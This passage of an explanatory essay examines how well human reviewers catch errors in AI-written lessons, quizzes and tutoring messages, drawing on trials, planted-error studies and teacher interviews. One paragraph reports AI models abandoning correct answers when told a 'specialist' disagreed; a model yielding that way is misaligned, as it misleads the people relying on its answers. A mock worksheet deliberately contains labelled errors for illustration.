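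Whenever a student got the first question in a short unit wrong, the platform offered help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a prewritten hint about their mistake, and 74 to chat with a tutor. For each chat session, they then randomised whether the tutor wrote every message alone or LearnLM drafted the messages for the tutor to approve, edit or replace. The researchers asked tutors to revise each draft until they would be happy to send it as their own. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers, and ten had taught for more than ten years.

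LearnLM's task was easier than the lesson planner's because its instructions included the question, the student's wrong answer, the misconception that probably caused it, and an explanation of the correct answer. McKee and colleagues acknowledge that this information partly explains LearnLM's strong performance, and that the trial provides little evidence about subjects such as history and literature.

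Tutors sent 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts (74.4%) exactly as LearnLM wrote them. The figure rises to 76.4% if we include drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. They edited or rewrote 926 drafts, and the median change was 59 characters.

The most common reason for an edit was pacing, at 44.3%. The researchers had instructed LearnLM to teach by asking questions, and it sometimes kept asking them after the student had the answer and wanted to leave. In one case, a student had chosen the right option and LearnLM asked why it was right. The tutor cut the question and explained the step instead. Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone. One tutor thought the emojis seemed fake and said students noticed.

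About a third of the edits (33.6%) made a message clearer or more accurate. For example, LearnLM asked a student what subtracting 0 from 20 meant in a graph problem, and the tutor instead asked directly how many students were in the class. The original question was hard to follow, though not false. Most of these tutors' contributions came from their teaching knowledge and attention to the student, and only a very small part involved correcting false mathematics.

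After a supervised LearnLM session, 93.0% of students answered the question correctly on their second attempt, compared with 91.2% after a session with a human tutor alone and 65.4% after a written hint. On the first question of the next topic, the LearnLM group scored 5.5 percentage points higher than the group with human tutors, though the 95% credible interval ran from −1.4 to +12.4, so the true difference could be zero. Because no students received LearnLM's drafts without review, the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the tutors' edits. Eedi's *Launched* announces a larger trial of a "constrained AI tutor", with four groups and 1,525 students in ten schools.

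Most of the tutors (82.4%) chose being able to help several students at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. To get a rough idea of the workload, the researchers ran a simulation in which six tutors worked as usual and six others played students. New sessions started every minute until the working tutor asked for help or went silent for more than a minute. Tutors reached this point with 3.5 simultaneous conversations when LearnLM drafted the messages, and with 2.3 when they wrote their own. The researchers estimate that a supervising tutor could handle about 41 sessions an hour, compared with 35 for a tutor working alone. At around eight drafts per session, a supervising tutor would have 11 seconds for each draft, including time to read the student's messages. The estimate also assumes that tutors could keep up for an hour the pace at which they stopped coping in the simulation.

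### Five errors in 3,617 drafts

After the trial, an AI model sorted the tutors' edits by apparent purpose, and two expert tutors checked its work. As part of this, tutors flagged drafts that were harmful or factually wrong. They found none that were harmful and five with errors, which McKee and colleagues report as 0.1% of all drafts. The last column shows how many single characters the tutor inserted, deleted or replaced.

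| Fault in LearnLM's draft | What the tutor did | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the student's answer for the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 | Changed 2 to 3 | 1 |
| Included the Chinese word for "triangle" in an English message | Deleted the word | 3 |
| Asked about "three numbers" when there were two | Changed "three" to "two" | 4 |
| Gave the student's chosen option, D, as "Certain" | Changed it to "Impossible" | 9 |
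| Gave option C as 0.3 and asked a garbled question about the chance of snow | Changed 0.3 to 0.5 and rewrote the question | 59 |

In the snow example, the tutor corrected the number and also pointed the student towards the rule they needed, with a new question about what the chances of snow and no snow must add up to.

None of the five corrections contains an obvious new mistake, although the first is hard to judge. The highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 3, but the question in LearnLM's draft was whether the student had said 2. If the student had said 2, the draft was accurate, and the tutor credited the student with an answer they never gave. More likely, the student said 3 and LearnLM misquoted them. The paper prints the messages without the surrounding conversations, so readers can't check.

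At least three of the errors seem to have been about something already on the tutor's screen, such as which option the student had chosen, so a tutor could catch them by rereading the conversation. The stray Chinese word was obvious. All of these are much easier to spot than a false statement that sounds right, like the one about shaving mirrors.

The table also shows that the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Correcting the highest common factor took one character, as did deleting an emoji. The 76.4% of drafts that tutors approved with "zero or minimal edits" therefore include one with a mathematical error that would have reached the student if the tutor had not corrected it.

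The 0.1% error rate needs more caution than any of these details because it is a minimum. McKee and colleagues describe an audit of all 3,617 LearnLM drafts, but by their account of the method, the search for errors covered only the 926 that tutors had edited or rewritten. The five errors found are 0.5% of those 926. The only check on the accuracy of the other 2,691 was the tutor's decision to send them, so the audit could not find an error that a tutor had missed and sent unchanged. A fairer test would have a maths specialist mark a random sample of the approved messages, with the full conversations alongside.

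## How can anyone tell what reviewers miss?

Neither the edit rates in Karnataka nor the audit of LearnLM's drafts could show how many errors reviewers missed, because an approved answer key looks the same in the log whether it is right or wrong.

To estimate recall, a publisher needs another source of information about how many errors there were. It can plant errors, compare what two reviewers found, or count the errors that users report after release.

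### Planting known errors

Suppose a publisher plants 20 wrong answer keys in a batch of AI-written quiz questions. The reviewer finds 16 of them, or 80%, along with 24 errors that the AI made. If the reviewer also caught 80% of the AI's errors, the AI made about 30 (24 divided by 0.8), and the reviewer missed about 6.

Twenty planted errors is a small sample, though. The 95% confidence interval for the reviewer's recall runs from about 58% to 92%, so between 2 and 17 errors could remain. The publisher also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before a child sees the quiz.

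Results from other fields suggest that qualified reviewers miss many errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a medical journal added nine major errors to published papers and sent them to 607 of its peer reviewers. On average, they found 2.6 of the nine, or 29%.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether primary care doctors would correct errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. According to a summary by PcMED Project, they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. These figures imply that doctors edited a fair number of faulty drafts without correcting the error, so an edit doesn't show that the reviewer caught it.

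### A test with falsified ratings

A study of teaching videos comes closer to children's material. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI judge that rates a video for a particular kind of learner, such as a 7th-grader who knows that living things are made of cells but has never heard of chromosomes. They then tested whether people notice when such a judge is wrong.

The 12 experts, recruited from universities in Taiwan, all had a degree and some teaching experience. Each scored 12 videos on physics, biology, maths and computer science, giving 1 to 5 for each of ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first did this alone. In a second round, they saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some of the scores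 were fake. Each fake score differed from the AI's real one by at least two points.

The experts' agreement averaged 2.73 for the 26 planted scores that the researchers judged valid, and 3.85 for 80 genuine scores that were close to the reference rating. The researchers summarised this difference with the AUC (area under the curve), which was 0.77. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen expert response to a planted score showed lower agreement than a randomly chosen response to one of these genuine scores, with a tie counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect discrimination 1.

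If we count an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted scores and also objected to 10% of the correct ones. The AUC of 0.77 should not be read as the share they caught. They caught larger falsifications more often, with 29% of the planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

They seldom changed their own ratings in response. The planted scores produced 312 ratings (12 experts for each of 26 scores), and the experts revised 21% of them. Of those revisions, 17% were misdirected, moving towards the false score and away from the reference, so only about 11 of the 312 ratings got worse by that definition. Dong and colleagues compare the 17% with a 16% rate of helpful revisions, but the 16% is a share of all ratings on correct AI scores, revised or not, so the two figures aren't comparable.

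The experts had already written down their own ratings, so if they ignored a false score, their original judgement stood. Most reviewers lack this advantage, which makes the result less reassuring. A reviewer checking an AI-written lesson starts from the AI's version, and if the reviewer does nothing, any errors stay in.

The study also can't show what people miss when they don't know the subject. The planted items were false ratings of videos rather than false statements in a lesson, and the researchers excluded any that people could detect only with knowledge from outside the video.

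One video happened to contain a real error of the excluded kind. Its narrator said that cells copy their DNA during prophase I, an early stage of meiosis, but they do so before meiosis begins. The AI judge flagged this single error, but all 12 experts missed it when they rated the video alone. They accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge.

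### Which errors to plant

The share of planted errors that reviewers catch depends heavily on how hard the errors are to spot. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was too basic to be a useful test, so Litvak made it harder, partly by deleting important information instead of adding mistakes. The best AI system then caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Human reviewers may differ, but a test made up only of wrong answer keys would not show whether a reviewer notices missing content, such as the learning objectives that GPT-4o left out in Karnataka.

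Planted errors can also be too easy to spot because they read oddly. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), an AI model inserted contradictions into research papers, and human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 didn't fit the surrounding sentences. A reviewer might notice the poor fit but miss the contradiction. Errors that an AI makes on its own are usually as fluent as the rest of the text.

The number of errors matters too. Reviewers who find one on every page will start looking for more, and may do better than they would in ordinary work. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) therefore spreads 12 errors across three copies of each paper. It also includes a clean copy to measure how often reviewers object to correct material.

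It also helps to decide beforehand what counts as a catch. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people requested changes to AI responses with planted faults. In one condition, they said they had noticed the specific fault in 50% of the faulty responses, but they named it in their requests for only 38%. If a reviewer doubts an incorrect answer key but approves it anyway, the child still gets it.

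For a children's quiz, a sensible test might include wrong answer keys, questions with two defensible answers, missing steps and fluently written false statements from each subject the reviewer covers. The publisher should then report the share of errors the reviewer caught for each type of error in each subject. A reviewer could find every wrong answer key in maths and none in physics, and that difference would not be visible in an overall average.

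### Comparing two reviewers

A publisher can estimate how many errors reviewers missed, without planting any, by having two people review the same material separately. Polya's *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976) explains the method. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* traces the formula to a 1949 paper and notes that demographers use it to estimate the number of vital events, such as births.

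Suppose reviewer A finds 12 errors, reviewer B finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. A found 8 of B's 10 errors, so we can estimate A's recall at 80%. If A's 12 errors are 80% of the total, there are 15 in all:

estimated total = (A's errors × B's errors) ÷ shared errors = 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

Together, they found 14 different errors (12 + 10 − 8), so about one remains. If the reviewers find no errors in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer. It is also unreliable when the overlap is small, because one more shared error would change the result a lot. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), a study of software inspection, suitable estimates of this kind need at least four inspectors.

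Polya calls it essential to assume that the two readers notice misprints independently, so that knowing B found an error doesn't make it more likely that A found it too. That assumption fails when both reviewers lack the same knowledge.

Suppose the material above contained 25 errors. Any careful reader could spot 15 of them, but the other 10 are false statements about physics, which neither reviewer has studied. A and B still find 12 and 10 errors, with 8 in common. The formula still gives a total of 15, which suggests that one error remains when there are actually 11. It estimates only the number of errors that reviewers like these could have found. Adding more reviewers who don't know physics won't help, because their findings will overlap even more and make the estimate look more trustworthy.

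The same problem arises, less severely, whenever some errors are harder to spot than others. Distributed Proofreaders, whose volunteers check digitised books, warns that Polya's formula then underestimates how many errors remain.

Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, examined a related model in which readers catch 90% of errors on average. If every error were equally easy to find, two readings of a text with 100 errors would leave one error on average, and four would leave 0.01. When Tierney let the difficulty vary, two readings left about two errors on average, and four left 0.22. A gap in knowledge that all the readers share is much more serious, because rereading won't help them find the errors it makes them miss.

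Medical research, where people screen long lists of studies for relevant ones, offers a hint that reviewers miss some of the same things. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites an experiment in which one screener missed 13% of the relevant studies on average and two together missed about 3%. Two screeners whose misses were independent would miss under 2%, but the gap is small enough to be chance.

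Reviewers with different knowledge cause the opposite problem. If a physicist finds 12 errors, a primary teacher finds 10, and only 2 are the same, the formula gives an estimate of 60 errors in total. The low overlap may only mean that they were looking for different things. Using both is still better, because together they found 20 errors. But to estimate how many remain, the publisher would need two physicists to check the physics and two teachers to check the teaching.

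### Errors reported after release

Some of the errors reviewers miss show up once children and teachers are using the material. A large recent example comes from Texas, where the state education agency developed its own maths and reading lessons, called Bluebonnet Learning. The case concerns school materials in general rather than AI drafts.

Texas's board of education approved the lessons in November 2024. Teachers and officials caught hundreds of errors after the material reached classrooms, according to WTOP's *Hundreds of corrections being issued for Texas’ Bible-infused curriculum* (2026). The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the faults included typos, wrong page numbers and 547 images with licensing problems, and that educators also complained of incorrect answer keys. The board approved about 4,200 changes in February 2026. The Texas Tribune later reported that printing and shipping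 new copies and disposing of the old ones could cost up to $8.4 million.

Four other publishers asked for 16 corrections between them, but the difference in counts isn't a reliable measure of how Bluebonnet compares in quality. The agency told The Texas Tribune that some of Bluebonnet's 4,200 changes were improvements suggested by teachers, and that it had to submit every change individually. Bluebonnet also has more components than the other products and had attracted national attention for its Bible stories. The number of reports depends on how many people use the material, how closely they look and how the changes are counted.

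User complaints reveal an error only if users recognise it, and learners often don't. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a statistics chatbot with planted errors. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, had access to a textbook and search engines, a button for reporting problems and a small bonus for using it. Even so, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). People with less experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors, so a publisher that relied on complaints would hear less about the problems these groups encountered.

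Children who get no bonus may report far fewer errors. Suppose each child has a 1% chance of reporting a wrong answer key, independently of the others. The chance that at least one child reports it is 22% in a class of 25 and 98% among 400 children. User reports can therefore work reasonably well for a widely used question, but badly for a worksheet that a teacher made for one class. A large audience doesn't help if no child or teacher recognises the error. Few complaints about a lesson on the seasons may mean that the lesson is right, or that it wrongly says summer comes from being closer to the Sun and most of its readers believe that too.

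### When review makes content worse

Reviewers can also add errors. If an AI-generated answer key correctly gives the tilt of the Earth's axis as the cause of the seasons, a reviewer who thinks the cause is the Earth's distance from the Sun may change it. Whether review reduces the number of errors depends on how common such false corrections are.

Let *p* be the share of AI-written items that are wrong, *r* the reviewer's recall, and *f* the share of correct items that the reviewer makes wrong. Assume that every error the reviewer finds gets a proper fix. Review then removes errors from a share *p* × *r* of all items and adds errors to a share (1 − *p*) × *f*. It lowers the number of errors only if:

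*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

The table applies this to an invented example in which two reviewers each check 10,000 questions, of which 0.5% are wrong. I rounded the results to whole questions.

| | Weaker reviewer | Stronger reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (*r*) | 30% | 80% |
| False-correction rate (*f*) | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Wrong questions before review | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong questions fixed | 15 | 40 |
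| Correct questions made wrong | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong questions after review | 55 | 15 |

The weaker reviewer introduces an error into one in 500 correct questions, or about 20 of the 9,950 in the quiz bank. That is more than the reviewer fixes among the 50 wrong questions, so the bank ends up with more errors than it started with.

Reviewers find this condition harder to meet as AI drafts become more accurate, because *r* must be more than (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* times as large as *f*. If 10% of the questions are wrong, the reviewer must be more than 9 times as likely to fix a wrong question as to spoil a correct one. If 0.5% are wrong, the reviewer must be more than 199 times as likely. The weaker reviewer does more good than harm only if more than about 1 question in 150 is wrong. For the stronger reviewer, the threshold is about 1 in 1,600.

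Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, derive the same condition and test it on AI models instead of people. Five models answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, and were then told that another assistant, described as a specialist, disagreed. All five were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but their accuracy still fell by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points because most of their original answers had been right. In a smaller test with newer models, one, Claude Opus 4.8, met the condition.

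Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as drafts improve, because the easy errors disappear first. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three older models corrected 16.7% of its own errors, while the others corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. Human reviewers also struggle to stay attentive when errors are rare.

The condition gives all errors equal weight, but a reviewer who fixes 15 wrong answer keys and introduces 20 misspellings has probably improved the quiz. Reviewers can also make correct material better to learn from, as the tutors did when they cut LearnLM's unnecessary questions.

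Publishers can check whether their own reviewers meet the condition without estimating *p*, *r* or *f*. The log records every fix and every false correction as a change, though it doesn't show missed errors. A subject specialist can go through the changes and count how many fixed a wrong item and how many introduced an error into a correct one. For the weaker reviewer in the table, the specialist would judge about 35 changes to the answers, plus any style edits, instead of re-marking 10,000 questions.

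## What does a reviewer miss without subject knowledge?

Few reviewers have time to compare every sentence of a lesson with a source, so most read it through and look up whatever seems doubtful. This works well when they know the subject, but a reviewer who doesn't may have an excellent textbook available and never open it, because nothing in the lesson seemed to need checking.

### What makes a reader suspicious

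A reader can doubt a sentence because it conflicts with something they know or because it looks careless. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) draws on interviews with ChatGPT users. One participant noticed incorrect points when they were already researching the topic, and another sometimes judged by odd phrasing ("a weird way to say it").

Careless writing used to be a reasonable clue to factual errors. A writer who misspelled "photosynthesis" might have been careless with the facts too, and a clean, well-organised page suggested that an editor had worked on it. The clue is much weaker with AI text, because false sentences usually have the same good spelling, tidy layout and confident tone as true ones. For example, the false statement about shaving mirrors in the Karnataka lesson plan read perfectly well.

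We can split a reviewer's chance of catching an error into three parts:

chance of catching it = chance of doubting it × chance of checking it once in doubt × chance that the check gives the right answer

In an invented example, a reviewer doubts 10% of false statements about electricity, checks 80% of those, and gets the right answer from 60% of the checks. This reviewer catches about 5% of the errors (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048). A better textbook might raise the last figure to 95%, but the reviewer would still catch fewer than 8%. A colleague with a physics degree who doubts 90% of the false statements would catch about 43%, even with the old textbook. A good source helps little when reviewers rarely doubt what they read, because they only check the statements they doubt.

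Something like this seems to have happened to the statistics learners who rarely reported their chatbot's planted errors, even though they had a textbook and search engines. Li and colleagues found that the missed errors harmed the learners' learning and their confidence in their own ability. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) list three reasons from earlier research why learners miss chatbot errors: they trust the chatbot too much, have too much to think about at once, and put quick results first. A paid reviewer ought to be warier than a learner, but a teacher checking a worksheet late at night may miss errors for much the same reasons.

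### A science page with five faults

Imagine that an AI model writes this page for a class of ten-year-olds:

> **Lighting a bulb**
>
> To light a bulb, you need a battery, a bulb and some wires. Join them in a loop, called a circuit, and an electric current will flow around it. A gap anywhere in the loop stops the current. The bulb uses up some of the current as it shines, so less current returns to the battery. Copper lets current through easliy, so most wires contain it. The Italian scientist Luigi Galvani built the first battery in 1800.
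>
> Question: A battery and two bulbs form a single loop. You unscrew one bulb. What happens to the other?
>
> (a) It goes out. (b) It gets brighter. (c) It stays the same. (d) It flashes.
>
> Answer: (b)

Suppose an AI-generated worksheet on electric circuits contains five errors. A reviewer without subject knowledge can catch the misspelling "easliy" but may miss the other four. The answer key marks the wrong option for a question about unscrewing a bulb. The correct answer is (a), because unscrewing the bulb leaves a gap in the circuit. The worksheet also says that bulbs use up current, which is a common misconception. It calls a single cell a "battery", although the class textbook keeps that word for two or more cells joined together. It also credits the first battery to Galvani, who died in 1798, before Alessandro Volta invented it.

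The table gives a rough guess at how three reviewers would do. None of them looks anything up unless it seems wrong.

| Fault | Copy editor | Year 5 teacher with an English degree | Physicist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Wrong answer key | If they work through the question | If they work through the question | Yes |
| Current "used up" | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes |
| "Battery" for a single cell | No | Yes, if she teaches from the textbook | Unlikely |
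| Galvani for Volta | Unlikely | Unlikely | Perhaps |

Everyone can see the typo. Correcting it may even do some harm, because the editor has then found and fixed something and the page looks cleaner, even though four other faults remain.

A reviewer who knows no physics can still use the sentence about gaps to find the error in the answer key, but they have to answer the question before looking at the key. Someone who sees (b) first could easily accept it, because the passage contains the misconception that each bulb uses up some of the current, which implies that removing one bulb would leave more for the other.

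Reviewers without subject knowledge are most likely to miss the claim that a bulb uses up electric current. A bulb takes energy from the circuit and gives it out as light and heat, but the same amount of current flows back to the battery as left it. The misconception fits everyday experience, because batteries do run down and something must be getting used up. A teacher who learned it at school will agree with it, and might wrongly correct an accurate explanation.

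A physicist reviewing a lesson may not notice when it calls an AA cell a "battery", because physicists use that word like everyone else and the reviewer doesn't know that the children learned "cell" last week. Their class teacher notices at once because the pupils will meet "cell" in their test.

Galvani is a plausible mistake because he was Italian, worked in the right period, and is famous for making dead frogs' legs twitch with electricity. The physicist may remember that the volt is named after Volta and stop to check, but a physics degree includes very little history. Any of the three reviewers could settle it with one search, if they thought to search.

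A quick search doesn't always help, though. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots about several things that didn't exist. Google's Gemini described the outcomes of an invented summit on AI and democracy in Brussels and cited credible references on the same themes. A reviewer who clicked on the links and saw respectable websites could easily have stopped checking. The three academics who evaluated answers like this over several rounds had agreed to look for errors, yet as the tasks became denser they relied more on surface signs and let well-written wrong answers pass. Three people are too few to estimate how often this happens.

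### What teachers in Punjab check against

The closest evidence on teachers comes from *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (Farooq, Khan and Raza, 2026), which draws on interviews with 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan. The teachers used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and the province's school department had issued no guidelines on their use. Unlike in Karnataka, where curators reviewed the output first, these teachers mostly used it without such a review.

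Farooq and colleagues found that teachers gave work to AI only when something outside the model, such as a textbook or marking scheme, defined a correct result and the teacher was able to apply that standard. Nine of the 13 teachers accepted drafts or substantial help with lesson plans, but none would let AI draft the learning objectives. That limit was sensible, given how many objectives were missing from the AI's drafts in Karnataka.

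The second condition depends on subject knowledge, as one teacher with 17 years' experience found. The teacher, who taught science at several private schools, was preparing to teach differentiation, an unfamiliar topic, for the IGCSE, an international exam usually taken at 16. Two attempts to teach it with AI support failed, and the lesson worked only after the teacher went back to the textbook. The teacher's rule is now to read the textbook first and use AI once the topic makes sense.

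In those two lessons, the teacher's 17 years of teaching science didn't make up for not knowing the topic. Farooq and colleagues don't explain what went wrong. The AI's material may have contained errors, or it may have been correct but the teacher couldn't tell which parts mattered.

A physics teacher in the study warned that AI can give incorrect content a polished structure, and that a teacher without a grounding in the subject would pass it on. The same teacher also warned that ChatGPT's explanations could go far beyond the depth the syllabus required. Such explanations may be accurate but unsuitable for the class.

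A computer science teacher who asked AI for a 12-question exam paper knew the textbook well enough to see that only three or four of the questions matched it. The others weren't necessarily wrong, but they would have tested children on material outside their course. He kept using AI to write tests and checked each paper against the textbook. At another institution, a vice-principal banned teachers from using ChatGPT after an AI-assisted answer contradicted the prescribed textbook, although some kept using it informally. Exams in Punjab follow the textbook closely, so children there can lose marks for a departure that an English or American teacher might accept.

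One rural teacher, who teaches several subjects, used AI to understand concepts and then explained them to students in simpler words. This reverses the science teacher's rule and is probably very common. The teacher then judges whatever the AI writes next by what she learned from it. If she learns from the AI that bulbs use up current, a worksheet with the same mistake will look right to her and even seem to confirm what she has learned.

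All of this comes from participants' accounts of their own work. Nobody watched the teachers check anything or counted the errors that reached a class, so we can use the study to explain how errors get through, but not to estimate how often they do.

### Diagrams, data and early maths

AI-made pictures and animations are harder to judge in some ways because they look finished. In *Beyond Text* (Tseng, Lam and colleagues, 2025), 12 educators from New York used Claude 3.5, a model from 2024, to make games, animations and interactive charts for teaching. One of the researchers later checked the results for accuracy. The facts were right, but several diagrams were wrong. Some mislabelled the direction of gravity or of the normal force (the push of a surface on an object resting on it). A number line for "greater than" was missing the open circle that shows the number itself isn't included.

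Tseng and colleagues don't report whether the teachers had noticed these faults, but they do describe one fault that a teacher saw immediately. She had asked for an animation of a chain reaction, and the dominoes fell one after another without touching. She thought finding the mistake and trying to fix it could be a good exercise for her pupils.

Anyone who has played with dominoes could have caught that error. An arrow pointing the wrong way on a force diagram is just as visible, but a reviewer will notice the mistake only if they know which way the arrow should point.

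Some of the educators also trusted data without good reason. One, who taught biology and physical science, was impressed that students could see "actual reliable data". When a researcher asked how she knew it was reliable, she realised that Claude hadn't given any sources. The facts were accurate, so her trust did no harm this time. But she hadn't checked them, and wrong figures in the same neat chart might have impressed her just as much.

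Material for the youngest children poses a particular problem because adults tend to think it is too simple to get wrong. In *The AI Mirror*, Betts (2025), an early maths specialist who develops a digital tool for parents and teachers, describes more than a thousand hours spent getting several AI models to write maths activities for small children. She once asked ChatGPT for activities to help four- and five-year-olds notice size and use words like "big" and "tiny". ChatGPT suggested sorting a spoon, a book and a pillow into big, medium and small. Sorting comes later in her sequence of skills, because a child has to compare several objects and keep a rule in mind. After she explained this, the revised activities included putting three sticks in order of size, which comes later still.

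Parents were also meant to say, "The tree is tall and wide, but the flower is very short and small." Betts objected that "short" describes length and "small" describes overall size, and that a child who mixes these up may later assume that a taller container always holds more water. Other models made similar mistakes, such as confusing reciting numbers in order with counting objects one by one.

Most adults would see nothing wrong with any of these activities. The spoon really is smaller than the pillow, and a flower can be both short and small. Only someone who knows how children learn to measure would object, and perhaps not every specialist would object to everything on Betts's list. She argues that the teachers and parents who turn to AI for help with early maths are the least able to see its mistakes. This is plausible, but she supports it with examples from her own work and didn't test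 whether teachers or parents would have noticed the mistakes.

### Do people who know more catch more?

Experiments can test this more directly, although the available ones used students rather than teachers. *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein, 2023) surveyed 102 physics students at the University of Göttingen and analysed responses from 97. The students saw three mechanics questions, each with four answers. The researchers told them that ChatGPT had written all the answers, but it had written only three of the four for each question, all of them faulty in some way. The researchers had written the fourth, which was correct.

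Before reading the answers, students estimated how many points out of six they would have scored on the question in an exam. They then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for language.

The first question was about rolling motion, and most students had worked through it in class a few weeks earlier. They rated the correct answer 4.0 for accuracy and the three faulty answers about 2.1 on average, even though they rated the language of the faulty answers about 3.6. So these students had no great difficulty recognising a well-written wrong answer.

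The gap between the correct answer and the faulty ones was wider among students who had given themselves a higher score. These self-estimates accounted for 14% of the variation in the gap on the first question and 11% on the second, which was about waves. The result for the second question was only just statistically significant.

This pattern disappeared on the third question, which was why scraps of paper at the bottom of a stirred glass of water collect in the middle. (Friction slows the water at the bottom, which sets up a flow towards the centre.) Most students hadn't met the problem before. One of ChatGPT's answers attributed it to a "buoyancy effect", with the scraps settling in the middle through a "natural balancing of the currents". Dahlkemper and colleagues write in their summary that students rated a ChatGPT answer as highly as the correct one. In their detailed results, however,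 students rated the correct answer slightly higher for accuracy, a statistically significant difference, and rated the language of the two about equally.

General distrust of AI wasn't enough to help the students. Of the 85 who gave an opinion, 50 strongly agreed that a chatbot's answers aren't always correct, but someone can know this and still not know which answer is wrong. The students also saw four conflicting answers to one question, which was a strong hint that some of them were false. A teacher checking an AI worksheet normally doesn't get that hint, because the worksheet gives only one answer.

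Students who liked the language of an answer also tended to rate it as more accurate, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.60. Good writing may have misled them, or students who knew an answer was wrong may have marked down its language as well.

The students estimated their own knowledge instead of taking a test, and people often misjudge how much they know. The ChatGPT version dates from January 2023. Current models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, but their remaining mistakes are probably no easier for a beginner to spot.

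A later experiment, *When LLMs Hallucinate*, gave maths learners AI feedback with varying numbers of errors. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback. Even the group whose feedback was always wrong learned something. The researchers attribute this to these learners noticing the errors, spending longer on the feedback and thinking harder about it.

This encouraging result is compatible with the harm that Li and colleagues found, despite the apparent conflict, if what matters is whether the learner notices the errors. A learner whose feedback is wrong every time has many chances to become suspicious, but one wrong answer key in a year of correct ones gives no such warning to the child or to the adult who reviewed it.

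A reviewer's attitude to AI also matters. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people used a chatbot to search for information. Those who trusted chatbots more did better when its first answer was right, but worse when it was wrong. This suggests that a sceptical reviewer without subject knowledge can catch more errors than a trusting one. But when most of the material is correct, the sceptic will spend a lot of time looking up true statements and may sometimes change them.

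Teachers did not review material for children in any of these experiments. The results support the idea that knowing a topic helps people reject wrong answers about it, but a publisher can't use them to estimate how many more errors a physicist would catch in a science quiz than a non-specialist would.

### How often this happens

Reviewing outside one's subject is a normal part of primary teaching, because one teacher usually takes a class for most of the week. England's national curriculum has 11 subjects for children aged 7 to 11. If a teacher with a history degree uses AI equally across these subjects, about ten in eleven of her reviews will be outside her degree subject. She will still know more than enough to review many of those lessons, such as one on times tables.

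In the Punjab study, three of the six government-school teachers taught several subjects, and one of them did so for every grade from 1 to 8. One of the teachers in New York taught English, maths, science and social studies. Neither study used a random sample, so these examples can't show how common this is nationally. Secondary teachers teach fewer subjects, but schools that can't hire a physics teacher may ask a biology teacher to cover physics. Because she has a science degree, she and others may trust her checking more than they should.

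Teachers who specialise in young children don't always know what those children can do in each subject. Betts cites a study in which preschool teachers tried to identify which maths skills were suitable for four-year-olds. They were right 66% of the time for numeracy, 70% for patterns and 73% for spatial and geometric thinking. Only 25% reported substantial professional development in early maths. The study didn't involve AI, but a teacher who misjudges a third of numeracy skills may not notice when an AI activity is pitched at the wrong stage.

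### What non-specialists catch, and what specialists miss

Non-specialists can still usefully review AI material, because many faults can be spotted without subject knowledge. One of Betts's examples was an activity that called for 50 to 100 small pieces of food during an ordinary family meal. Any parent would have seen that this was absurd, even without training in early maths. Anyone who reread the conversation could also have spotted most of the errors that tutors caught in LearnLM's messages.

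*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4, now an old model, wrote for 70 university statistics students after a mock exam in January 2024. The model had the lecturers' correct answers to work from, but 7% of the feedback contained an error.

Some of these errors were obvious. Feedback on a question about cat and dog owners included birds and fish. Ten students who answered in euros were told they were wrong because the answer was 30 cents. Other errors were much harder to see. Eight pieces of feedback confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order (small, medium, large), with nominal ones, whose categories don't (red, green, blue). Herklotz and colleagues worry most about these subtle errors, because a convincing wrong explanation can teach a wrong concept without anyone noticing. They didn't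 test which errors the students noticed, so the division into obvious and subtle errors is their judgement, though a reasonable one.

So the Karnataka curator who trusted ordinary teachers to spot the small things wrong with a lesson was probably right about the obvious ones.

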